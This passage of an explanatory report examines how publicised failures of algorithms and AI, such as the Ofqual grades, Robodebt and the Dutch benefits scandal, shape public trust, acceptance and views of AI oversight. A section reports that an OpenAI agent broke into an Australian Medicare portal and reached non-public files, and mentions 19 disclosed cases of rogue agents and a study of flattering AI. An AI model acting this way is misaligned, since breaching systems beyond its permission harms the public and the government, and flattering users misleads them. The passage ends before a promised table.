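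Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to use AI well". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with it, which researchers can compare with the share who say so when asked directly. Ding and colleagues did not run such a test, so the size of the problem in their data is unknown.

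Even candid answers that a survey scores the same may mean different things in different countries. A Norwegian who says she is confident that her government will use AI in the public interest may be counting on courts, journalists and opposition parties to catch it if it doesn't. A Saudi who gives the same answer can't be counting on opposition parties, because Saudi Arabia has none. He may think his rulers are competent, or he may see no point in doubting people he can't replace.

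People's confidence in a system also depends on what they can find out about it. Rice and Wu note that government control of the media varies between the places they studied. If Lotte's tax office wrongly accused thousands of honest people, she would probably read about it in a Belgian newspaper. Where newspapers can't report such errors, people may stay confident in a system for years because they never hear that it has failed.

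## How publicised failures change trust and acceptance

Suppose a Belgian newspaper reports that the audit system has wrongly accused 3,000 people of fraud. The system hasn't harmed Lotte, whose own return went through without trouble, and it may still be catching cheats. If she approves of it less after reading the article, it may be because she now thinks it works badly or that the tax office doesn't check its results.

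Publicised failures help separate the effects of personal benefit and trust on acceptance because they change what people know about a system without changing what most of them get from it. Experiments with news stories measure how people react within minutes. Polls taken before and after real failures measure changes in opinion that last for weeks or years, but other events in between also affect the results.

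### Why bad news may weigh more than good news

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic proposed the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research on nuclear energy, people reported that bad news affected their trust much more than good news did. Poortinga and Pidgeon found the same pattern in a British survey of 396 people about GM food (*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, 2004).

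The asymmetry need not be irrational. Imagine that Lotte thinks the tax office is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a scandal breaks in 1% of years at a careful office and in 10% of years at a careless one. After a scandal, the probability that the office is careful is

.01 / (.01 + .10) = .09

and after a year without one it is

.99 / (.99 + .90) = .52

so a scandal lowers her confidence from 50% to 9%, while a quiet year raises it by only two points. Careless offices have quiet years too, so a quiet year tells her little. If she kept reasoning like this, it would take about 24 quiet years to bring her confidence back to 50%.

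The surveys are weaker evidence than this arithmetic might suggest. Respondents predicted how events would affect their trust, and people may predict their own reactions badly. Bad events also tend to be more dramatic than the good events researchers compare them with, since an accident has no equally striking opposite. News about a policy tends to change trust more than news about a single event, presumably because a policy is a better guide to what an organisation will do next.

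### How existing attitudes filter the news

People also judge news by what they already think. Someone who trusts the tax office may see 3,000 false accusations as a mistake that it will correct, while someone who distrusts it may see them as confirmation. Poortinga and Pidgeon were able to test this in Britain because opinion on GM food was divided there. They found that people's reactions to news depended on their prior beliefs as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

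*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reached a similar result in two surveys, one about the nuclear power industry and one about the food supply. People's judgements of those in charge depended on both the type of news and how much they had trusted the industry beforehand. Trust can therefore protect an institution for a while. If it does, the gap between trusting and distrusting people should widen after a failure, making trust a better predictor of acceptance.

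### Biased and opaque algorithms in American government

In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson measured how much a failure lowers support for AI in government by comparing people who read about one with people who didn't. In June 2019, 1,460 American adults each read about an algorithm that a local agency used either to estimate a child's risk of abuse or to help decide whether a detainee could go free before trial without paying bail. A quarter of participants read nothing more. The others also read that the algorithm was biased, that officials couldn't see how it reached its recommendations, or that people affected by it lost contact with a human official.

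The table shows how far each failure lowered the average answer. The first three outcomes are measured on a scale from −10 to 10, and the last is measured on a scale from 1 to 7. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Failure described | Feeling about the algorithm's use | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of services | Expected effect on oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
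| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 | −0.26 |
| Opacity | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 | (−0.14) |
| No human response | −0.78 | (−0.41) | (−0.73) | (−0.17) |

Bias lowered people's feeling about the algorithm's use by a little under a third of a standard deviation, or 7.5% of the scale, and opacity lowered it by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the German survey by Wenzelburger and colleagues, support rose by only 3% of the scale when the algorithm detected about 90% of cases instead of 10%. The comparison is rough because the countries, uses and questions differ, but it suggests that a described failure can outweigh a very large improvement in performance.

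Schiff and colleagues conclude that the public cares most about fairness, then transparency, and least about human contact. The order is the same for liberals and conservatives, but the gap between fairness and transparency is uncertain. Bias worsened feelings about the algorithm's use by 0.42 points more than opacity did, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.38, so chance could easily have produced it.

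People who read about bias reacted more negatively even though they thought the algorithm *less* likely to affect them (last column), so fear for themselves doesn't explain their reaction. They seem to have objected on behalf of the children or detainees, or because they expected worse services in general.

Conservatives rated the algorithms higher than liberals did in almost every version, but the failures lowered both groups' ratings by similar amounts. This is weak evidence against the idea that prior attitudes affect how people respond to bad news, because the groups were small and political ideology is a poor measure of what someone thinks of algorithms. The experiment also provides limited evidence about institutional trust, because it measured trust in the algorithm's decisions rather than in the agency.

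### From one algorithm to the next

A failure in one office could also lower acceptance of AI in uninvolved offices. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 people. In the first, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose weekly home care was cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, which was true, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, in Kentucky was to miscalculate.

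The average was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The difference was about the same in a sample that matched the American population and in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology. People generalise an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise a person's failure to other people, which Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference.

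Their explanation is that people see algorithms as all alike. In another study, participants rated the algorithms doing such work across the country as more similar to one another (5.60) than the people doing it (4.46). Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms did not predict who generalised more. When participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that these had little in common, their expectation of failure fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. That result was largely predictable, though, since anyone who believed the text had little reason to generalise.

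Human supervision had a similar effect. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, people rated the chance of errors in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm there decided alone and 4.30 if an official decided with its help. They may have assumed that the official would catch mistakes.

Transference also depended on people's prior discomfort with technology. It was significant only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point discomfort scale, where the average was 3.41. So a scandal may do most to turn people against other algorithms if they were already uneasy about technology.

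Longoni and colleagues then asked whether people would still apply for a public service they needed after reading about a failure elsewhere. The table shows participants' reluctance to apply, from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely). The last column shows the share of the difference in reluctance that expected errors account for.

| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure | Share explained by expected errors |
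|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 25% |
| Benefits for poor families | 3.97 | 2.93 | 30% |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 | 24% |

Another study found the same for trust in an institution. After reading about a failure to prevent child abuse in one police department, people rated their trust in another department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it employed a person. The errors people expected explained about 24% of that gap.

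A dislike of algorithms deciding on benefits or watching for child abuse may explain the other 70 to 76%, and people might have expressed it without reading about any failure. These studies can't rule that out because they compare an algorithm's failure with a person's and have no group that read about neither. They show that people generalise more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people, but they don't show how much a failure lowers trust or willingness to apply.

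Other experiments suggest that people generalise too much from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people assume AI struggles with whatever humans find hard. If an AI miscounts the letters in a word, they therefore expect it to do badly at harder tasks, though it may be very good at them. A tax program that sent a bill to a dead man might similarly lose more public support than one that misjudged thousands of complicated returns.

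### Where the blame falls

A failure can make people blame the technology, the organisation that used it or the body that should have supervised it, and their acceptance of other systems depends on which they blame. Suppose Lotte hears that a program used by the tax office has failed. If she blames the program, she may reject similar programs everywhere. If she blames the tax office, she might still accept the same program at a hospital. If she blames the data protection authority, she has reason to doubt every system it has approved.

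Earlier experiments, which Longoni and colleagues review, found that people often blame an algorithm less than they would blame a person. They respond less negatively to a company's harmful mistake when an algorithm caused it, and discrimination by an algorithm outrages them less than discrimination by a human. These findings are compatible with algorithmic transference, though they seem to contradict it, because people can excuse an algorithm more readily and still expect the next one to fail, whereas they can blame a person for a mistake that is little evidence about her colleagues.

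Whether a news story attributes a failure to an algorithm, a person or a company may therefore affect how far distrust spreads. In one of the transference studies, participants read that an algorithm, a person or a company had miscalculated unemployment benefits, then rated how likely another of the same kind was to make the same mistake. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another company. Blaming "the algorithm" in a news story may thus protect the office that bought it while reducing trust in offices that use better algorithms.

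### A fatal crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. American investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber's safety practices and Arizona's oversight of testing.

Surveys by the American Automobile Association, a motoring organisation, give a rough before-and-after comparison. The share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and was still 71% in January 2019. With samples of about 1,000 people, the ten-point rise is far too large to be chance.

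The crash was probably one cause of the rise, but a Tesla using driver assistance was in another fatal crash five days later, which also made the news. The share had earlier fallen 15 points in less than a year, from 78% in early 2017, without any event that would obviously explain it. Opinion of a technology few people have used can shift a lot in either direction. The question was also about riding in a car, which is closer to use than to acceptance, and it did not cover trust in Uber or in Arizona's government.

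### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed for their students. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results, so a strong student at a school with weak results could lose a grade. About 39% of A-level grades came out lower than the teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days later the government replaced the adjusted grades with the teachers' own. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although a public body had approved it.

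The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, polled the public before the controversy and again in October. It reported in its 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decision-making that the share of people who knew organisations used algorithms to help make decisions about them had risen from 57% to 62%. Among those who knew, the share who objected in principle to a fair and accurate algorithm helping to make such decisions rose from 19% to 23%.

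A rise of four points is small for a national scandal that affected hundreds of thousands of families. But the question may have missed much of the damage, because people had to suppose that the algorithm was fair and accurate, and the exam grades had given them reason to doubt that. Someone who lost AI-specific trust could stop believing that a public body would build a fair algorithm, yet still accept one in principle.

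### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case most resembles what might happen at Lotte's tax office. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. It chose which applications to check using a risk model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials and strict laws then turned small errors, such as a missing signature, into ruinous debts. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

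Two months later, the prime minister's party won the general election and gained a seat. The result shows that a government's largest party can keep its support even after a failure brings that government down. It doesn't show that voters forgave the tax authority. They were choosing among parties during a pandemic, and many may have cared about the scandal but cared more about other issues.

National figures on trust are just as hard to interpret. Trust in Dutch political institutions rose in 2020, early in the pandemic, while parliament was investigating the scandal, and fell over the next two years. The same period included lockdowns and the longest coalition talks in the country's history. To isolate the scandal's effect, researchers would need to have asked the same people how much they trusted the tax authority before and after learning of the scandal, and ideally how much they trusted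 an uninvolved public body too.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme contained no machine learning, only a bad calculation. From 2015, the government compared the income that people on welfare had reported every two weeks with an average of their yearly income from tax records. Take a woman who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year and then lost her job. Spread over 26 fortnights, her income was

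26,000 / 26 = 1,000 dollars per fortnight

so it looked as if she had earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight in which she had correctly reported nothing. The system then claimed a debt, and she had to prove it wrong. The government sent such claims to hundreds of thousands of people before it conceded in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

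A before-and-after comparison is difficult because the failure became public in stages. Welfare recipients were complaining by early 2017, the legal concession came almost three years later, and the commission's hearings brought new revelations for months. Meanwhile, trust in the federal government rose sharply in 2020, when Australians broadly approved of its response to the pandemic.

Australia's acceptance of AI was among the lowest in the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues. Acceptance was about as low in New Zealand, which had no scandal comparable to Robodebt, so something the two countries share explains Australia's low acceptance better than Robodebt does. Robodebt could still have made Australians warier of automation in welfare.

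### The Medicare breach of 2026

In June 2026, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

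Here the government was the victim. It had not chosen to use the agent, and no one had offered Australians any benefit from it. But the government was also responsible for the website's security and for its response after OpenAI informed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worries in Canberra. OpenAI apologised within days and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). People who followed the story could have lost trust in the company, the government, both or neither.

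No poll found so far measures the breach's effect. The closest figures come from the pollster Roy Morgan, which ranks the brands that Australians distrust most. *Bunnings on top but Australians don't trust major supermarkets or tech companies* (Dobbin, 2026) reports that OpenAI became the 12th most distrusted brand in the 12 months to September 2026, four places worse than before. But at most the last week of those 12 months came after the disclosure, and Dobbin gives concerns about data use and privacy as the reason. An earlier Roy Morgan release, *Bunnings is Australia's most trusted brand; but distrust continues to grow*, already referred to distrust of AI brands such as OpenAI.

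Australians had also become warier of AI itself before they heard of the breach. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 34% thought AI's potential benefits to society outweighed its risks, down from 45% in 2024. In Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), people surveyed in February had to choose between strict and minimal rules for AI, and 69% chose strict ones.

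These figures can serve as a baseline, but only if later polls allow for the trend. The share in the Lowy Institute's poll fell by 5.5 points a year. If the same fall continued, it would reach

34 − 5.5 = 28.5%

in 2027 even if the breach had no effect at all. Only a clearly lower figure would suggest that the breach, or something else in the same period, had made a difference.

The breach was one of a series. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Publishing these cases could lower trust in OpenAI, because people hear more bad news about it than about a competitor that stays silent. People who see all AI agents as alike will expect the competitor's agents to misbehave too. But publication may also raise trust by persuading people that OpenAI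 is candid about its mistakes. Comparing trust in OpenAI with trust in its competitors, before and after such a disclosure, would help to separate these effects.

### Whether failures are a third predictor

If nearly everyone in a country has heard of a scandal, it can't explain why Lotte accepts the audit system and her neighbour doesn't. It may lower acceptance across the country without making either of them easier to predict. A failure can be a predictor only where some people know about it and others don't. Researchers could then add it to the regression:

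acceptance = constant + *b*₁ × benefit + *b*₂ × trust + *b*₃ × knows of the failure + error

If the failure lowers acceptance only by reducing people's expected benefit or their trust in the institution, *b*₃ will be zero, just as trust's coefficient was zero when trust affected acceptance only through expected benefit.

The failure could still have a large total effect. In the invented survey of a thousand taxpayers, the standardised coefficients were .36 for benefit and .23 for trust. Suppose that news of the 3,000 false accusations lowers trust in the tax office by half a standard deviation, and expected benefit by only a fifth. Acceptance then falls by

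0.5 × .23 + 0.2 × .36 = .19

standard deviations, and more than half of the fall comes through trust, although benefit is the stronger predictor. The factor that best predicts who accepts AI need not be the one that a scandal changes most.

The best evidence on real failures comes from the Swiss panel survey of attitudes to nuclear power before and after the Fukushima disaster. Acceptance, perceived benefit and trust were all lower after the accident, and perceived risk was higher, but the links between them stayed much the same. People who had trusted more before the accident tended to trust more after it. The disaster therefore seems to have changed how people rated these factors without adding a new one.

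The AI experiments support the same conclusion less firmly. When Schiff and colleagues told people that an algorithm was biased, their expectations of service quality fell about as much as their favourability towards its use. They may have liked the algorithm less because they expected less benefit from it, but they answered both questions in the same sitting, so a general bad impression could have lowered both ratings. In the British experiment on opacity, dependency and the inability to appeal decisions, trust in government and approval of AI both fell.

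Failures may also reduce acceptance by raising perceived risk, as the growing British concern about AI in welfare decisions suggests. The Ada Lovelace Institute didn't ask survey respondents what had caused their concern, so reports of failures are only one possible reason. People saw more danger in this use than before, but no less benefit. Perceived risk is distinct from both benefit and trust, so if a failure lowered acceptance only by raising perceived risk, a comparison that included only benefit and trust would still show a *b*₃ below zero.

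Publicised failures are therefore better understood as events that change trust, perceived risk and expected benefit than as a separate predictor of acceptance. The evidence is strongest for nuclear power. A firmer answer for AI would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to read about a failure or not, then measures expected benefit, institutional trust, perceived risk and acceptance separately.

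### How long the effects last

The surveys show that fear of driverless cars was still high nine months after the crash in Arizona. The exam polls show a small change two months after the grades came out. We can't tell from either what happened to trust in the institutions involved.

The longest record concerns biotechnology in Britain, where a series of negative media stories appeared in the mid to late 1990s. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* used the Eurobarometer, a regular survey across the European Union, to track public trust in those responsible for managing the risks. Trust fell between 1996 and 1999, as the asymmetry principle predicts, but rose sharply between 1999 and 2002. The principle, under which trust is slow to rebuild, does not predict this recovery.

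Institutions change, but the earlier calculation, in which Lotte needed 24 quiet years, assumed that an office is either always careful or always careless. In 2000, after a run of food scandals, the British government set up an independent regulator, the Food Standards Agency, and people may have judged the new arrangements afresh. By then supermarkets had also removed GM ingredients from their own products, so the public had less to worry about. These changes may explain more of the recovery than forgetting does. Because the Eurobarometer questions new people each time, it can't show whether the people who regained trust were the same ones who had lost it.

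Average trust can also recover even if some people never regain theirs. A Dutch parent who lost her savings because of a false accusation has more reason to remember it than someone who read about it in the newspaper, but there are too few such parents to affect a national average much.

If trust takes about three years to recover, as it did for British biotechnology, the time between failures matters as much as their size. OpenAI published its 19 cases within a few months. Trust would have no time to recover between failures at that pace, and polls would show a gradual decline that nobody could trace to a single event.

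## What the evidence means for the legitimacy of AI oversight

When a failure lowers trust in the bodies that run or supervise AI, those bodies will want to win it back. Suppose a data protection authority supervises the audit system at Lotte's tax office, and the authority's director wants the public to see this oversight as legitimate. Research on why people accept AI can help her persuade them, but she can't use it to determine whether the authority deserves their support.

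### Perceived legitimacy and the right to decide

Pollsters can measure perceived legitimacy by asking people whether they think an authority has the right to decide. Whether it really has that right depends on the law, how it makes decisions and whom it answers to, and people can be wrong about this. Some Australians, for example, paid unlawful Robodebt claims because they wrongly believed the government was entitled to the money.

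Political scientists often distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated participation ("input") from results ("output"), and Vivien Schmidt later added fair procedure ("throughput"). The authority would gain legitimacy through participation if citizens had a say, directly or through parliament, in which systems it may approve. It would gain legitimacy through fair procedure if it applied the same rules to every case, gave reasons and allowed appeals. It would gain legitimacy through results if the audit system caught cheats and left honest people alone.

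Expected benefit corresponds to legitimacy by results. Institutional trust doesn't correspond to any single source of legitimacy, because Lotte may trust the authority for its competence, fairness or accountability to parliament. Even if trust predicted acceptance better than benefit does, the director wouldn't know which of these to improve. *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026) reviewed surveys from several countries and found that perceived legitimacy depends on both procedure and results, including transparency, accountability, performance and how AI distributes gains and losses.

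Knowing what predicts public approval of AI doesn't settle who should make decisions about it. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that people who judge AI governance only by its outcomes risk overlooking procedure. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they ask what should be under legitimate control and who should have a say in it. Surveys can measure public opinion on those questions, but they can't establish which answers are right.

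According to a paper whose abstract The Living Library reposted, public bodies may even gain perceived legitimacy without becoming more open, by justifying their decisions and so avoiding the harms of full transparency. But a justification can satisfy people without being true. The tax office could tell Lotte that it selected her return because of an unusual deduction when the program had actually flagged it because of her postcode.

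### The argument for winning trust

Many governments and companies want the public to trust their oversight because they expect trust to make people accept AI. Gillespie and colleagues, for example, call trust "central to sustained acceptance and adoption". As a reason for overseers to seek trust, the argument has three premises:

1. It is good for people to accept the AI that institutions use.
2. People accept AI more when they trust the bodies that oversee it.
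3. Overseers can raise that trust.

The second premise has some support. Americans were more willing to accept the same policing tool from a local sheriff than from the FBI, and Europeans with consistently higher political trust had more positive attitudes to AI. But the size of the effect is uncertain. General trust in government was only a weak predictor in the British and Japanese data, and the stronger result for institutions in the 47-country model may be inflated because the questions about institutions partly measure acceptance itself.

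Most of this evidence also concerns bodies that *use* AI, or government in general. The sheriff's office runs the tool and doesn't supervise anyone else's. The 47-country survey asked about laws and safeguards, but not about any particular regulator. Lotte might trust the tax office without ever having heard of the data protection authority. Little research has tested whether trust in an overseer raises acceptance separately from trust in the body it oversees.

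### Trust that an overseer does not deserve

The first premise is false if the system has serious flaws that people can't see. If the audit program wrongly accuses thousands of people, it would be better for taxpayers to object than to accept it, and a regulator who reassured them would make matters worse.

For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that more trust is not a sensible aim in itself. People should trust those who are trustworthy and withhold trust from those who aren't. Institutions should therefore try to be trustworthy and give people good evidence for judging whether they are.

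In a hypothetical example, one tax office is careful and another is careless, and half of the taxpayers at each trust their office. An advertising campaign raises trust in both offices to 60%. Publishing independent audit results instead raises trust in the careful office to 70% and lowers trust in the careless one to 30%. The last column shows the share of people who judge their office correctly, by trusting the careful one or distrusting the careless one, if both offices serve the same number of people.

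| | Trust the careful office | Trust the careless office | Average trust | Judge their office correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After advertising | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| After publishing audits | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

A ministry that looked only at average trust would choose the advertising, although it does not help people tell the offices apart. Most surveys of trust in AI have the same limitation, because they measure how much people trust an institution but not how well it works.

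### Why stated willingness doesn't show that assurance works

The main evidence for the third premise comes from the 47-country survey. Gillespie and colleagues asked about eight assurance measures, including monitoring a system's accuracy, letting humans override it and making clear who is accountable for errors. On average, 83% of people agreed they would be more willing to trust an AI system with such measures in place. Agreement was highest for the right to keep one's data out of the system (86%) and lowest for assurance by an independent third party (74%). Gillespie and colleagues conclude that these measures can strengthen trust.

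The question's wording makes it hard to disagree, though. It begins "I would be more willing to trust an AI system (specific application) if" and then names something desirable, without mentioning any drawback. Someone who would never rely on AI can still agree that monitoring would make her a little more willing to trust it. People may also be wrong about how they would react, since official promises of safeguards hardly changed trust or support in the Belgian experiments.

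A safeguard can't reassure people who don't know it exists, and 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. The same share said assurance would make them more willing to trust AI, so at least 66% of respondents must have given both answers (83 + 83 − 100).

The trend over time is another reason for doubt. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who said that assurance would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%. Yet people's ratings of the adequacy of current laws did not improve, and employees' trust in AI at work fell slightly. Gillespie and colleagues link the rise to growing worry about risks. If they are right, the 83% shows how much people want safeguards rather than how much safeguards would change their trust.

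### What happens when people receive assurance

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of assurance on 520 people. Three groups imagined investing inherited money through a robo-advisor, a program that makes investments for its customers. One group read nothing about its quality, another read that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased, and the third read that formal verification had proved it would take their preferences into account. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only some inputs. A fourth group had a certified human advisor instead.

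The type of assurance had almost no effect on participants' trust, but their trust changed substantially when they learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed. A proof covering every input is much better evidence about a program than the result of one investment, which can fail through bad luck, but the proof is much harder for most people to appreciate. If the public judges AI oversight the same way, a regulator could do excellent technical work and gain little trust from it.

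Other research on certificates is mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust, and research in which seals raised trust in online shops. Perhaps a label helps only when people trust a product too little to begin with. Who issues the label may matter too. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant wanted a central body in charge of AI labels so that companies couldn't make up their own.

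Even when a message changes trust, people may not act differently. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that flattered them. Labels warning about the flattery or its effects lowered trust in the system by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed people. A regulator that required such labels might see trust fall in a survey and wrongly conclude that people had become more careful.

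### Whether a new law changes trust

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures public trust before and after a new AI law, audit requirement or regulator. The closest evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. For *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing*, researchers surveyed people in Germany three times around that date, starting with 2,095 people in April, and gave some respondents information about the law as an experiment. Neither the surveys nor the experiment provided evidence that the GDPR had raised trust in organisations that collect data.

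Many respondents had little chance to react to the law, because only about four in ten answers showed real knowledge of what it contained. The result also covers a short period. People might come to trust data collectors more after seeing a regulator fine one of them, or less after learning how many break the law.

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, faces the same problem. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports on a survey of 1,001 people, 68% of whom also had little or no confidence in official efforts to control AI risks. Among Germans in the 47-country survey, the share who considered AI laws adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024. The Act is unlikely to have caused that fall if most people hadn't heard of it, but passing it evidently didn't prevent the fall.

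Researchers could measure the Act's effect by surveying the same people in Germany and Switzerland, which is outside the EU, before and after the Act's main rules apply. If trust rose more in Germany, and mostly among people who had heard of the rules, the Act would be a plausible cause.

British trust in biotechnology's risk managers recovered after 1999, which is a more hopeful precedent, though the new food regulator may explain only part of the recovery. The third premise is therefore doubtful for announcements and certificates, and largely untested for an overseer that builds a record over several years.

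### What each predictor implies for overseers

If expected benefit drives acceptance, people may not notice weak oversight until someone gets hurt. Suppose the audit system wrongly accuses one in every 1,000 honest taxpayers each year, and that Lotte would hear about it if it happened to any of 200 people she knows. The chance that she hears of no case in a year is

.999²⁰⁰ = .82

so about four in five people in her position would see nothing wrong. In a country with seven million honest taxpayers, the system would meanwhile accuse 7,000 of them falsely every year. If the errors fell mainly on a minority, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, most people outside it would be even less likely to hear of a case. An overseer in this situation can't wait for complaints. It has to look for errors itself, for example by checking a random sample of accusations, and it needs legal powers and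 funding that don't depend on public alarm.

If trust drives acceptance, the overseer's record and independence matter from the start, because people decide whether to accept the system before they see any results. Lotte would want to know who appoints the director, who pays for the inspections and whether the authority has ever stopped a system. An authority controlled by the finance ministry would have a weaker claim to her trust, even if its inspectors were excellent.

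Independent oversight may not make the public more accepting of AI. When people in Germany chose between burglary algorithms, they valued independent testing no more than inspection by the police themselves. A weak overseer could therefore gain about as much acceptance as a strong one. High trust is also a problem if it leads people to excuse early signs of trouble, so someone needs to check a trusted overseer's work too.

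Income differences also suggest that satisfaction with AI oversight may depend on whether people gain from AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 69% of people with high incomes considered AI regulation and laws sufficient, compared with 28% of people with low incomes. The high-income group was also more likely to expect benefits from AI (90% versus 74%). These figures pool 47 countries with different laws, so part of the gap may come from where the two groups live. Within one country, however, both groups live under the same AI laws, so a large gap there would mean that at least one group was judging something other than the text of the law, perhaps how well it protects people like them.

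### Whom people want as a regulator

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted more oversight of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

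Frequent AI users want oversight almost as much as everyone else does. In the Navigator Research poll, 62% of frequent users supported more regulation, and 73% of daily users told Agsten and Bruine de Bruin that the government was doing too little. Most of these users don't think current rules are enough, whatever benefit they get from AI.

They agree much less on who should regulate AI. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to do it.

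| Body trusted to regulate AI | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of the bodies listed | 17% |

Fewer than half of respondents picked even the most popular choice, although each could pick three. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that a December 2025 Fox News poll had found a similar mix of broad support for caution and little agreement on who should regulate. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports that people in a 25-country Pew survey tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI.

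Wanting regulation therefore doesn't require trust in the regulator. The clearest example is data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 78% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate them, while 59% distrusted the national government on the issue. At least 37% must have held both views (78 + 59 − 100). These people may see the government as the only body strong enough to restrain technology companies, which even more Americans distrusted (71%).

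Asking people to choose between whole proposals better shows how much the regulator's identity matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran this kind of study, a conjoint experiment, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

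People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation (roughly 56% and 44%). But in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so those choices couldn't reveal a preference. Among the other pairs, the share who chose safety was about

(.56 − .43 × .50) / .57 = .61

or three in five. The gap between governments and firms was only about a quarter as large, which by the same calculation means that about 53% chose the government's rules when the proposals differed on this point. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. What the rules are for seems to matter more to people than who writes them. However, the experiment didn't offer independent experts, the most popular choice in the American poll.

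Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match public preferences. That is plausible, but the experiment measured preferences and did not test whether people would trust or obey the rules they preferred.

### Trust, perceived risk and support for regulation

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to test how trust relates to support for regulation. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. They conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation.

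That conclusion needs qualifying. The table shows the results for slowing down AI, using the one question that asked directly about trust in governments.

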